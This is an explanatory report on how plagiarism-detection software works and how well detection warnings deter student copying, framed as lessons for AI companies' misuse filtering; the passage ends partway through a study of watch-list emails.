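# Lessons from Plagiarism Detection for Detecting AI Misuse

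## What are plagiarism detection and AI misuse filtering each trying to do?

Plagiarism detection checks written work for material that its named author took from elsewhere. Universities once relied on markers to recognize copied material from memory, but since the late 1990s they have increasingly used software. AI misuse filtering is newer. Companies that run frontier AI systems, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, screen users' requests and the models' responses to try to stop exchanges that would help someone attack a computer network, build a weapon or commit fraud.

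Plagiarism detection and AI misuse filtering both try to find offending items among a larger number of innocent ones, and in both, offenders adapt once they learn what the checker looks for. Universities have been doing this for much longer than AI companies. They have also tried teaching students the rules, punishing offenders more harshly, pursuing businesses that sell essays, and setting work that is harder to fake. How much an AI company can learn from their experience depends first on how similar the two tasks are.

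### What each has to judge

A university wants to know whether finished work is the student's own. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition of plagiarism as using words, ideas or other work from an identifiable source without crediting it, for some benefit, where readers can fairly expect original authorship. Much of this cannot be established from the text alone. Text-matching software, which compares a submitted text with a store of earlier texts, can show that two documents share a paragraph. It cannot show what the assignment allowed, and stock phrases alone will produce matches. Foltýnek and colleagues therefore want a teacher to read the software's report and decide. Their definition fits chatbots poorly because machine-written text may have no identifiable source to credit, so universities now face the broader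 question of who or what did the work.

An AI company has to judge whether a request, or the answer to it, would help someone do harm. Its usual tool is the misuse classifier, a model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. The wording often doesn't reveal whether a request is harmful, because a network administrator and an intruder can ask the same question about the same software flaw. The company may also know almost nothing about the person asking, and it has seconds to decide. A university checking an essay for plagiarism has weeks, knows the student's name, has a record of their earlier work and can call them in for an interview. However, the company can act before any damage occurs, while the university flags an essay only after the student has handed it in.

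### From copied books to chatbots

Students copied from books and one another long before software could detect it, and some paid other people to write for them. Buerger (2021), in *Pens for Hire*, traces the earliest known commercial essay service to New York in 1933, when a ghostwriter calling himself G. H. Smith began selling papers at prices from $3 for a book report to $700 for a dissertation. New York authorities charged six people over such businesses in 1960. By 1971, a firm called Termpapers Unlimited was selling stock essays at $2 a page and custom ones at $3.50. Businesses that sell assignments written to order are now called essay mills.

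The web made copying quicker. School Sucks, a site offering free essays, opened in 1996 and had almost 1.6 million visits in its first years, according to Barrie and Presti's *Digital plagiarism* (2000). According to Vie's *Historicizing the Rise of Turnitin.com*, John Barrie, then a teaching assistant at Berkeley, created a class website in 1994 where students reviewed one another's papers, and he came to believe that 15 to 30% of the 123 students had plagiarised in some form. He responded by building a database of papers. Plagiarism.org opened in April 1999 and its successor, Turnitin, in January 2000. The service kept every paper it checked, so that later submissions could be compared against it.

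Some universities and states took the sellers of term papers to court instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Term Papers At the Click Of a Mouse* describes a federal lawsuit that Boston University brought in 1997 against eight online term-paper companies. Time's *Crackdown on Fakes* covers an earlier court action by New York's attorney general against a term-paper company in the 1970s.

Text matching does little to detect an essay that someone else wrote from scratch. Clarke and Lancaster (2006), in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*, considered buying such work the successor to ordinary plagiarism and called it contract cheating. The term now covers any work that a student asks someone else to do and then submits, whether or not the student paid for it.

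Chatbots reached a mass public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Universities might well permit much of this help, such as explaining a concept (61%). But 12% of the students had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in the 2024 survey.

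### A model of the decision to cheat

Each of these changes altered what cheating costs and what it risks, and economists have a compact way of writing that down. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way. Carried over to coursework, and simplified, a student cheats if

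**gain > price + moral cost + (chance of getting caught × penalty)**

Cheating can get a student a better grade or more free time than doing the work honestly. The drawbacks are the money spent, the effort of finding a source and disguising it, and the student's own discomfort at being dishonest.

Invented figures show how the terms combine. Suppose a student values a bought essay at £300 more than his own, the essay costs £100, and he would pay £50 to avoid a guilty conscience. Getting caught would be as bad for him as losing £5,000, and he thinks the chance of it is 2%. The expected penalty is then £100 and the right-hand side comes to £250, which is less than £300, so he buys the essay. If he thinks the chance is 4%, the right-hand side comes to £350 and he writes the essay himself.

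Universities' measures act on different terms.

| Measure | Term it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Chance of getting caught | Software finds the copied paragraph |
| Penalties | Penalty | The university fails the student where it used to issue a warning |
| Teaching | Moral cost, and some of the gain | Students see the point of the rule and can manage the work themselves |
| Task redesign | Gain or price | A bought essay earns nothing in a supervised exam |
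| Action against suppliers | Price | Essays become harder to find, or dearer |

The history above fits the same scheme. The web made copying easier, text matching raised the chance of getting caught at it, and chatbots made new text nearly free. A measure that acts on only one method can also push people to another, which is called displacement. *Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015) asserts, without measuring it, that scanning software pushed cheats towards bought essays. The trade that Buerger describes was already more than sixty years old when Turnitin opened, so text matching can at most have enlarged it.

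In the simple inequality, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker also allowed for attitudes to risk, which can make the two effects differ. People with judicial experience commonly held that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and he showed that within his model this is true only if offenders like taking risks. Criminologists have another explanation for why certainty deters more. Baird and Clare (2017), in *Removing the opportunity for contract cheating in business capstones*, summarise research in which offenders choose with limited time and information, and give far more weight to what they perceive in the moment than to later punishment. On that account, the formula must use the student's own estimate of the chance of getting caught, which may be far from the true chance.

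Rigby and colleagues tested this with 90 students at three UK universities, two to three weeks before a real assignment was due. The students chose among hypothetical essays that differed in price, grade, risk of detection and penalty, or could buy none. They also chose among gambles for real money, to measure their risk aversion. Half the students chose to buy at least one essay. Purchases fell as the risk of detection and the penalty rose, and students who were less risk-averse were more willing to buy. The other half refused every offer, which looks like a moral objection that no grade on offer could outweigh, though a strong fear of being caught would produce the same choices. Because no one was actually paying for an essay or risking a degree, the directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes.

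An older survey fits the model less neatly. Bunn, Caudill and Gropper (1992), in *Crime in the Classroom*, questioned 476 students in introductory economics courses at Auburn University in Alabama. Of these, 239 admitted having cheated on a test or assignment, and only 17 said they had ever been caught. The punishment students expected had no statistically significant relation to whether they had cheated. Bunn and colleagues suggest that the students did not expect to get caught. If so, the result is consistent with the model, because even a large penalty deters little when the perceived chance of being caught is close to zero. Students who had seen others cheat were more likely to have cheated themselves, by an estimated 41 percentage points. Seeing others cheat may make it feel less wrong or seem less risky, or people who cheat may simply be more likely to notice it. A single survey cannot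 show which explanation is right.

The inequality also describes someone who wants an AI system's help with a fraud, except that a filter that blocks the answer takes away the gain from that attempt even if nobody identifies or punishes the user.

### Error rates, base rate and precision

Becker looked for the enforcement policy that minimized the total cost to society, which he calculated by adding the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. He did not include the harm to people punished by mistake. A checker that works from probabilities will lead to some mistaken punishments, and calculating how many requires four quantities.

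The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that a detector flags. The false-negative rate is the share of offending items that it misses. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are offending. Precision is the share of flagged items that are offending, and it matters most to a tutor who has a flagged essay to judge.

In a hypothetical example, a detector checks 10,000 essays, catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

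| | 1,000 essays AI-written | 100 essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 800 | 80 |
| AI-written essays missed | 200 | 20 |
| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 90% | 45% |

Both columns use the same detector. Correct flags fall by 90% because there are fewer AI-written essays to find, while false flags rise slightly because there are more honest essays to flag by mistake. Precision drops below one half when the base rate is under about 1.2%. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate even when more than half of the accusations at a particular university are wrong.

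The university could make the detector more cautious, but someone has to decide whether flagging an honest essay is worse than missing an AI-written one. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest essays but catches just half of the AI-written ones. With 100 AI-written essays, it gives 50 correct flags and about 10 false ones. Precision rises to roughly 83%, but the number of AI-written essays missed also rises, from 20 to 50.

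The base rate depends on what counts as an offence. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, it could be 94% if any use of generative AI broke the rules, or 12% if only pasting in its text did. Another 25% of students had edited AI-generated text before using it, and universities may disagree about whether that is an offence. These figures count students who have ever done these things, so the share of essays in any one batch will be different and is probably lower.

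False accusations do harm beyond the students who face them. In the same poll, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI tools, down from 53% a year earlier. Some of these students may have been would-be cheats, but others were avoiding uses that their university allows. One respondent who had never written an assignment with AI described constant worry that a detector would flag their work. False flags can also weaken deterrence, because honest students who run some of the same risk of being punished as cheats have less to gain by staying honest.

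### Detection and incentive redesign

Incentive redesign means changing a task, its rewards, its penalties or who has access, so that misuse is less rewarding or harder, without having to recognise each offending item. One test that separates it from detection is whether a measure would still work if nobody could tell an honest item from a dishonest one. Text matching would be useless in that case. Bunn and colleagues mention that a lecturer can spread students out and hand out several versions of the exam. Both measures would still work, because a neighbour's answers would be hard to see and might be for a different question.

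Much of the thinking behind redesign comes from situational crime prevention, which focuses more on the settings where crimes happen than on the people who commit them. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) lists five groups of techniques: increasing the effort, increasing the risk, reducing the rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses. Baird and Clare recommend the approach for controlling contract cheating because it does not rely solely on catching and convicting people. However, it still includes ordinary surveillance as a way of increasing the risk.

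So the two overlap, most visibly in penalties. Raising a penalty changes an incentive, but if there is no chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is still zero. Barrie argued for his database on these grounds. In the account Vie quotes, he wanted to deter plagiarists more than catch them, and thought deterrence needed a real threat of discovery. In response to bought essays, Clarke and Lancaster called for both more automated detection and redesigned assessments in the same paper.

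A university or an AI company with a limited budget has to choose how much to spend on detecting plagiarism or misuse and how much on making it less worthwhile. The question is what each approach has achieved in universities, and how much of that would hold for a company whose users may be strangers and whose worst cases are far more serious than a degree earned by cheating.

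## How does text-matching software work, and what does it miss?

Text-matching software may store billions of documents, too many to compare with an essay one at a time. Most published methods therefore reduce each document to a small set of numbers, called fingerprints, and look for numbers that two documents share.

### From an essay to its fingerprints

Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, set out one such method in full. It has six steps.

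1. Normalise the text. The software removes differences that should not count, such as spacing, punctuation and capital letters.
2. Cut the text into overlapping runs of k characters or k words. The first run starts at the first word, the second run at the second word, and so on, so a text of n words has n − k + 1 runs.
3. Hash each run. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, and with a good function two different texts almost never do.
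4. Keep some of the hashes as the document's fingerprints, and record where in the document each one came from.
5. Look up the fingerprints in an index, which lists, for each number, the stored documents that contain it and the position in each.
6. Join neighbouring hits. If two fingerprints follow one another in the essay and also in a stored document, the software merges them into one longer passage.

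Schleimer and colleagues count k in characters, but the method works the same way with words, which are easier to follow on the page.

The software reports common phrases if k is too small and misses text copied in small pieces if k is too large. The three researchers, who had experience with a working plagiarism service, found that for each type of document there was some k at which the reported matches were probably real copying, but a slightly smaller k produced many obvious false matches. They based this on looking through results informally, not on measurements.

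A "rolling" hash, which Karp and Rabin invented for searching long strings, reduces the computation needed to hash every run. It treats the characters in a run as the digits of one large number. To get the next run's hash, the software drops the first digit, shifts the others along and adds a new digit at the end.

Almost every character in a document starts a new run, so an index of every hash would take up more space than the documents themselves. Keeping every tenth hash would save space, but adding a word at the beginning shifts every later run, so the two copies no longer keep the same hashes. An older rule keeps only the hashes divisible by a fixed number, such as 50. That rule survives insertions, but it doesn't limit the gap between one kept hash and the next. On 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters in which the rule kept no hashes,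 so a passage copied from inside that stretch would not have produced a match.

### The winnowing rule

Winnowing is their way of closing the gaps. The user chooses two lengths: k, below which a match is just noise, and t, the length at which the software must not miss a match. The software then slides a window along the hashes, covering w of them at a time, where

**w = t − k + 1**

The algorithm hashes every run of k words and keeps the smallest hash in each window of t − k + 1 consecutive hashes, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. It ignores shared runs shorter than k words because it never hashes anything that short. It finds at least part of every shared run of t or more words, because t words produce enough hashes to fill a window. That window contains the same hashes in both documents, so the algorithm keeps the same smallest hash from each. It may or may not find shared runs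 of at least k but fewer than t words.

For example, suppose k is four words and t is six, so w is three, and the store contains the sentence "Rising rents pushed poorer families out of the city centre during the 1990s." The hashes below are invented.

| Run of four words | Hash | Kept as a fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|
| rising rents pushed poorer | 52 | |
| rents pushed poorer families | 31 | yes |
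| pushed poorer families out | 77 | |
| poorer families out of | 18 | yes |
| families out of the | 64 | |
| out of the city | 43 | yes |
| of the city centre | 90 | |
| the city centre during | 25 | yes |
| city centre during the | 71 | |
| centre during the 1990s | 36 | |

The first window holds 52, 31 and 77, so the software keeps 31. It keeps 18 from the next three windows, 43 from the one after that, and 25 from the last three.

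Now a student writes, "Historians agree that rising rents pushed poorer families out of the city centre." The new opening produces three new hashes, say 66, 29 and 83, and the other seven runs have the same hashes as before. Winnowing keeps 29, 31, 18 and 43. Three of these are already in the index, in the same order, so the software joins them and reports "rents pushed poorer families out of the city". The reported passage leaves out one word at each end of the real match, which Schleimer and colleagues say is usual.

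Another student writes: "Rising rents forced poorer households out of the town centre during the 1990s." Only three of the thirteen words are different, but just one four-word run still matches, "centre during the 1990s". Its hash, 36, is not among the stored fingerprints, so the software reports nothing. The guarantee does not apply because the matching run is shorter than six words.

A third student reads the same sentence and writes, "By 2000, few people on low incomes could still afford to live downtown." The two sentences share no run of four words, so they have no hash in common, and storing every hash in the table would not help. A reader comparing them would see at once that the idea is the same. Translation is the extreme case, since a translated passage may share only names and numbers with its source.

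Real systems use longer runs. In their web test, Schleimer and colleagues set k at 50 characters and w at 100, so the software was guaranteed to detect any shared passage of at least 149 characters, or about thirty words with spaces removed. It kept about 2% of nearly two billion hashes, which agreed with their formula for the share winnowing keeps on random data, 2/(w + 1). With the same storage, the divisibility rule would leave a given 149-character passage with no fingerprint about 13.5% of the time. They also proved that any method that selects hashes using only the contents of each window must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1) of them. A better rule of that type could therefore save at most a quarter of the storage, and no selection rule could recover a match that rewording had removed.

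### COPS, MOSS and Turnitin's private store

Some of the first work on text matching was meant to protect publishers who were afraid to put valuable text online, rather than to catch students who plagiarized. In *Copy Detection Mechanisms for Digital Documents*, Brin, Davis and Garcia-Molina (1994) first considered preventing copying altogether, for example with sealed printers that could decrypt a document only for its buyer, or documents that contacted the publisher every time someone opened them. They thought such schemes were cumbersome and got in the way of honest users. They proposed instead to assume that most people are honest, give them the text, and look for the ones who break the rules.

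COPS, a prototype built by Brin and colleagues, split each registered document into sentences and hashed them. If a new document shared more than a set fraction of its sentences with a registered one, COPS flagged it. A person then had to read both, because papers can share a sentence without one plagiarising the other. The researchers gave the example of "The proof is as follows", which appears in many scientific papers.

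Brin and colleagues also proposed measuring how well a check resists evasion by the smallest number of changes that lets a copy through. If a system hashes the whole document as one piece, changing a single character is enough. If it hashes sentences and flags documents with more than 60% in common, someone copying a 100-sentence document has to alter at least 40 sentences. Hashing overlapping pairs of sentences roughly halves that number, because each alteration changes two pairs. Longer pieces produce fewer accidental matches, but a single change is more likely to affect each one. Brin and colleagues accepted that a determined person could change every sentence, and aimed only to make copying hard. Changing every sentence took a fair amount of work in 1994, but software can now do most of that work by rewriting a whole essay in seconds.

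MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) uses winnowing. According to Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, it dates from 1994 and has mainly been used to find copied code in programming classes. An instructor uploads a batch of programs, and MOSS ranks the pairs by how much they share and highlights the matching parts. Instructors can also upload code they gave the class, so that MOSS discards matches to it. Schleimer and colleagues write that nobody has ever reported a false positive from MOSS, but by "false positive" they mean a hash collision, where two different strings get the same number. Two students can still write similar code without copying, and MOSS would correctly report the similarity.

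Turnitin compares each essay with a much larger collection than one class's programs. By the company's count, the collection holds 1.8 billion student papers, more than 99 billion web pages and 89.4 million articles from subscription sources. Turnitin says it breaks the text into phrases, gives each an ID and looks for the same phrases in its database, a process that resembles fingerprinting. Competitors can also crawl the web, but they can't crawl the student papers that Turnitin has kept.

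Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) reports that 6.16% of all submissions since April 2023 had a similarity score above 80%. Of these, 91% mainly matched other student papers, 7.8% mainly matched the internet, and about 1% mainly matched publications. So about 5.6% of all submissions were near-copies of student papers in Turnitin's private store, and a competing tool that searched only public sources would miss most of them unless the same text was also online.

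The company presents these submissions as "traditional" plagiarism, but its data don't fully support that label. A student who retakes a course and hands in their own old essay would also score above 80%, and the press release gives no count of such cases. The share was 6.86% in the three years before ChatGPT, so near-complete overlap with earlier work has become only slightly less common.

### A test of fifteen systems

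Vendors' descriptions give little idea of how much copying their software misses. To find out, Foltýnek and colleagues asked 63 vendors to take part in a test. Twenty agreed, and 15 systems remained after exclusions and one withdrawal. The team did most of the testing between November 2018 and May 2019, using documents it had deliberately plagiarised in eight languages: Czech, English, German, Italian, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish.

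In each language, the team took a Wikipedia article and a text from another public source. They copied one third word for word, replaced words with synonyms in another third, and paraphrased the rest by hand. They also translated an English Wikipedia article, half by machine and half by hand. Another document combined paragraphs from five sources, in copied, synonym-replaced and paraphrased versions. Two or three people examined every report and scored it from 0 (one sentence or less of the plagiarised text found) to 5 (all or nearly all of it found). They ignored the systems' own percentages, which they considered potentially misleading.

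The first column of figures below averages the scores that Foltýnek and colleagues list for each system.

| How the text was disguised | Average of 15 systems | Turnitin | Urkund | Akademia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied word for word | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Synonyms replaced | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Paraphrased by hand | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Translated | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The scores fall from top to bottom, as the fingerprinting example would predict, because synonyms leave some runs intact, a paraphrase leaves few, and a translation leaves almost none. The low score for undisguised text is more surprising. A 2 on the team's scale means that a system found at most half of the copied text.

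When the source was Wikipedia, which anyone can download and store, the systems' average score for detecting word-for-word copying rose to 3.9. Turnitin scored 4.9 and Urkund, a Swedish system, scored 5.0. Matching therefore works almost perfectly on undisguised text if the system has stored the source. The systems scored badly on other sources largely because they often hadn't stored them. Only one system found a Czech student thesis from 2010 that was freely available on a university's website, and none found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal.

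The Wikipedia results also show the effect of rewording more clearly, because a missing source is much less likely to explain a low score. The average score fell from 3.9 for copied text to 2.9 for text with synonyms and 1.5 for paraphrase. The best systems, Turnitin and Urkund, did well on synonyms, scoring 4.2 and 4.6, but scored only 2.0 and 2.7 on paraphrase.

Scores also varied widely by language. Turnitin scored 3.7 on the English documents and 1.6 on the Czech ones. PlagScan had the best English score, 4.0, but scored 1.3 in Slovak. A university that chooses software based on its English results could get much weaker protection in another language.

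Across all sources, single-source and multi-source documents both averaged 1.9, but individual systems differed. PlagAware rose from 2.3 on single-source documents to 3.3 on multi-source ones, while Unicheck fell from 2.3 to 1.8. Foltýnek and colleagues think multi-source documents can be easier to detect because the system is more likely to hold at least one of the sources. A marker who sees one match may check the rest of the essay more closely.

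Overall, the team rated none of the 15 systems "useful", its top category. It rated five partially useful (including Turnitin and Urkund), seven marginally useful, and three unsuited to academic institutions.

The test probably understated Turnitin's performance, because the team deliberately left out documents behind paywalls and used public sources, so Turnitin's private store of student papers could add little. Some of the researchers also help organise conferences that receive money from Turnitin, Urkund and two other vendors in the test, and one had received an award from Turnitin. This is less worrying because the results were unflattering. The test's age is a bigger problem, since several vendors told the team that they had already fixed the faults it found, as vendors had also done after earlier tests. But paraphrase and translation had long been weak points. Foltýnek and colleagues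 cite a 2006 comparison by Maurer, Kappe and Zaka in which the software of the day failed on both.

### Why a similarity score is not a verdict

The team also submitted original documents to test for false alarms. It judged that false positives spoiled the reports of four of the 15 systems, including Unicheck and Akademia. It does not give a false-positive rate, so we cannot calculate any system's precision, and the low number of bad reports is weak evidence of how the systems would perform on thousands of honest essays. All the systems sometimes counted correctly quoted material as similarity.

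A similarity score counts all matching text, whatever the reason for the match. Suppose two 2,000-word essays both score 20%. In one, the 400 matching words are the assignment question, the reference list and a few quotations with their sources. In the other, they are a single passage from another student's paper. A third essay, translated paragraph by paragraph from a foreign article, might score 3%. A marker who relied on the scores alone could not tell which of the first two essays to investigate and would clear the translated one.

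Scores also depend on factors unrelated to the student. Many websites carry old copies of Wikipedia articles, so a single passage from Wikipedia can show up as several small matches to different sites, and a careless teacher may misjudge how much the student took from each source. The same essay can also get a higher score a year later because the software's database has grown.

For these reasons, Foltýnek and colleagues want vendors to replace the single percentage with measures such as the number of matching passages and the length of the longest one. They say universities misuse the percentage by using it to decide whether work is plagiarized. Stanford says that relying on similarity scores alone is a misuse of MOSS, and expects someone to examine the code and make a case against the student that holds up without the score. The University of Illinois' *Canvas@Illinois, Turnitin, Enhanced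 Similarity Report* tells instructors that the score does not determine plagiarism and that they should take quotations, citations and bibliographies into account.

The matched passages are much better evidence than the score. A panel can put an essay next to its source and see the copying without trusting the software or understanding how it works. The student can do the same, and can point out a quotation mark that the software missed. In the 2020 test, however, only four of the 15 systems fully supported a side-by-side view on screen, and only Urkund offered one in its downloadable report. Disciplinary panels often work from the downloaded report because some members have no access to the system.

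Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues looked for plagiarism and self-plagiarism among 284,834 documents that the preprint server arXiv had collected over 14 years. Their method used winnowing to select text fingerprints. It set aside sentences containing word sequences common across the collection, then counted two papers as similar only if they shared enough similar sentences. This reduces false positives from stock phrases, but someone still has to decide whether an author had a good reason to reuse a paragraph.

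### Comparing more than exact wording

Rewording defeats fingerprints because they depend on exact runs of text. Shivakumar and Garcia-Molina's *The SCAM Approach to Copy Detection in Digital Libraries* describes SCAM, an early system that tried a looser comparison. According to Schleimer and colleagues, one of its ideas is to represent each document by a profile of the words it uses and treat two documents as similar if their profiles are close. Reordering the words doesn't change the profile, but replacing or translating them does.

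Akademia, a system from Kosovo, was the only one in the 2020 test that analysed meaning, and it let users choose a language in which to look for translated sources. It scored 1.1 out of 5 on translated text, while no other system scored above 0.5. It still found only a small part of the plagiarism, and it was below average on word-for-word copying. Foltýnek and colleagues point out that its store was much smaller than those of other systems for the languages they tested. A larger store might have raised its score for translation, but it is unclear from the test by how much.

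For most translated documents, the other systems found matches only in the reference list, because titles and authors' names had stayed the same. Foltýnek and colleagues suggest that teachers treat a cluster of such matches as a possible sign of translation, but warn that two honest papers on the same subject may cite the same works in the same style. Some systems leave out reference lists by default, which removes both a source of false alarms and this clue.

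Comparing meaning has a similar drawback. Fifty students who answer the same question after the same lectures will make many of the same points, often in the same order. A system loose enough to recognise a paraphrase will find many similarities among their answers, and a panel won't have two identical passages to settle whether one student copied another. Akademia's report was one of the four spoiled by false alarms, though one system is too few to show that its semantic analysis was the cause.

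Vendors now also offer tools that look for signs of how someone produced a text, which is a different task from finding its source. SoftwareOne, a reseller, lists detection of AI paraphrasing as an add-on to Turnitin's ordinary matching, along with detection of AI writing and "insights into contract cheating".

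## Does the threat of detection stop students from copying?

Text matching misses much reworded copying and nearly all translated copying. It could still be worth paying for if knowing about it made students copy less, as John Barrie hoped when he built his database. Warning students also takes little work, because one email reaches a whole course, while every flagged essay takes up a marker's time.

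Researchers who tested warnings about detection have reported everything from no effect on copying to a fall of more than 80%. The results are more consistent for students who learn that a teacher has already caught them, and a short lesson in the rules may work with little threat of detection.

### Warning the whole class

Youmans (2011), in *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?*, tested the effect of warning students in two classes at California State University, Northridge. The professor told a randomly chosen half of the students that software would scan their term papers. The warning had no effect on plagiarism, although Youmans had predicted that the warned students would plagiarise less than their classmates.

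According to Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (2012), the other students expected their tutor to check their work, and everyone had already learned how Turnitin worked and signed a contract promising not to cheat. So Youmans was testing only whether a specific warning further deters students who know about the software and expect some kind of check. The study was also small, with 45 students in each group. Since 31% of the papers contained at least 10% unoriginal writing, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points on that measure between groups of this size, and the study could have missed a moderate deterrent effect.

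In a second study, Youmans warned all 37 students, who each wrote two papers. Students who knew more about detection software plagiarised less on the first paper, but this knowledge made no difference on the second, and students returned to the same sources they had copied from before. *Originality Detection Software In A Graduate Policy Course* (2011) reports that the effect also weakened among social work students, whose copying fell after their course adopted Turnitin and then rose part of the way back.

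Four students across Youmans's two studies clearly broke the plagiarism rules, and he had warned all four. He had warned about two-thirds of the students overall, so this would happen by chance roughly one time in six. One of the four said they had run out of time, and the other three said they did not know how to use other people's work fairly. These explanations are more informative than the count, because a threat of detection does little to solve either problem.

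*Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates* (Dench and Joyce, 2022) reports a far larger trial on homework that students completed in Excel. Dench and Joyce embedded a unique identifier in each student's software, which showed when someone had pasted in work from a classmate's file (Georgia Tech, *In Online Courses, Catching Cheaters May be More Effective Than Warning Them*). Joyce set out the design before the trial began, in *Nudging to Curb Online Cheating* (2019). A random half of each course got an email before the first project, reminding them that the system could detect cheating and that cheaters would go on a watch list. The other half got the email before the second project, so they served as the comparison group for the first.

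The email had little effect. The trial covered 3,888 student-course combinations. By the formula in Joyce's registration, a sample of that size would usually be enough to detect a fall in cheating from 10% to about 7%, so the trial is unlikely to have missed a large effect. But here too the comparison students had some warning, because every syllabus already stated that the software detected shared files. More than 10% of students had been cheating despite this. The researchers also could not confirm that students read the email.

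Studies without random assignment have produced very different results. In *Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software*, Stapleton (2012) compared two classes of 22 postgraduates he taught on the same course in Hong Kong. One class emailed its essays shortly before his institute introduced Turnitin, and had probably never heard of it. The other submitted through Turnitin. He ran both sets of essays through Turnitin and sorted the matches by hand.

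| Average share of each essay | Unaware class | Aware class |
|---|---|---|
| All matching text | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Apparently deliberate copying | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Careless citation | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Near copies and chance matches | 3.9% | 1.5% |

The difference in careless citation was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Stapleton reads this as deterrence, since a threat should affect people who mean to deceive more than people who forget quotation marks. That is a reasonable reading, but the result would have looked quite different if two students in the unaware class had enrolled in the other programme. Each had copied more than a quarter of their essay, and together they account for about half of the class's total, while half of the class had no deliberate copying at all. The aware class also got a half-hour tutorial on the software and could submit a draft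 as a trial, see what matched and revise it, so Stapleton cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the help. He also knew which class each essay came from when he judged what was deliberate.

The largest fall in copying came in a Croatian study by Bilić-Zulle and colleagues (2008), which gave successive years of medical students the same task, an essay based on an article that the instructor supplied. *Rational Ignorance in Education* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) reports that 66% of the first cohort's papers had more than 10% matching text, compared with 11% after the instructor announced that software would check the essays and that plagiarists would be penalized. A cohort in between was told what plagiarism was and how to avoid it, but not about software or penalties. Those students copied 17% of their text, compared with 21% in the first cohort and 2% in the cohort that was warned.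 This is the best evidence that the threat of detection and punishment can reduce copying more than explanation alone, although the cohorts were years apart and the software and penalties were introduced together.

The four studies differ in how much the comparison students already knew.

| Study | Comparison students knew | Warned students also got | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youmans | How Turnitin works, and that the tutor would check | A statement that software would scan this paper | No difference |
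| Dench and Joyce | The notice in the syllabus | An email reminder | Little effect |
| Stapleton | General warnings about plagiarism | A tutorial and trial submissions | Deliberate copying 4.8% against 0.2% |
| Bilić-Zulle and colleagues | That the essay should be original | A threat of software and penalties | Papers over the 10% line fell from 66% to 11% |

One explanation is that students respond when they first learn that software will check their work, and reminders add little. Another is that the large effects come from weakly designed studies. The available studies don't show which is right, because the comparison students in both randomised trials already knew about the software. The Croatian students also had unusually good reason to expect detection. Their instructor had chosen the articles and could compare every essay with its source, whereas a student copying from the open web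 can hope that the software has never stored the page.

### Telling students they have been caught

Copying remained common among warned students in Walker's *Measuring plagiarism* (2010). Walker checked 1,098 scripts by 569 students on a second-year business course in New Zealand between 2004 and 2008. The study guide explained Turnitin and the penalties for plagiarism, and he repeated the message in person or by newsletter. Plagiarism appeared in 31.4% of scripts for the first assignment, not counting those with only one or two copied sentences. The study had no unwarned group, so it is unknown how much higher the figure would have been without the warnings.

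Walker then told students in writing what he had found, and spoke to the serious offenders. Six weeks later, 21.0% of scripts for the second assignment contained plagiarism. Seventeen of the students he had caught never submitted that assignment, which might have lowered the rate. If all 17 had submitted another plagiarised script, the rate would still have been 23.5%.

The share of scripts whose main fault was copying word for word without naming the source fell from 14.8% to 7.1%. Sham paraphrase, Walker's term for citing a source but presenting its exact words as a paraphrase, fell only from 15.7% to 12.8%. He thinks many students added a citation to the passage he had marked and changed nothing else. He reports that only a third of the students he had caught stopped plagiarising.

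Rates of copying also rose over the five years, from 25.7% to 32.3% on the first assignment and from 15.1% to 27.4% on the second, while more of the university adopted Turnitin. Walker suggests several reasons, including faster internet access and a vague penalty policy that may have led students to doubt they would be punished. Turnitin's database was growing too, so it may have caught copying in 2008 that it would have missed in 2004.

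Dench and Joyce saw a stronger response. Later cheating attempts fell by at least 65% after students learned by email that the system had caught them and that they were on a watch list. Georgia Tech also reports that cheating in finance and management courses was 80 to 90% lower in the following semesters, and that it began falling before the researchers started policing those semesters. Dench attributes this to a change in culture, and students may well have told one another that the system worked.

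Copying spreadsheets is easier to give up than plagiarizing essays, because students can stop sharing files overnight but have to learn how to paraphrase. This may explain why students in this trial changed more than Walker's. The Excel identifier also made copying hard to dispute. However, only the reminder was randomly assigned. The watch-list email went to everyone the system had caught, and some of them would have behaved better next time anyway, for instance because they had only cheated once in a bad week.

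In *Distance Exams*, Humbert and Lambin (2023) studied 644 undergraduates taking a programming course at a French business school from home during the 2020 lockdown. Software that compared the students' code identified 230 who had probably worked together on a practice test, against instructions. Every student received an email about the exam rules. A randomly chosen half of the 230 also received a personal note warning that they were on a watch list and would be penalised for similar behaviour in the final exam.

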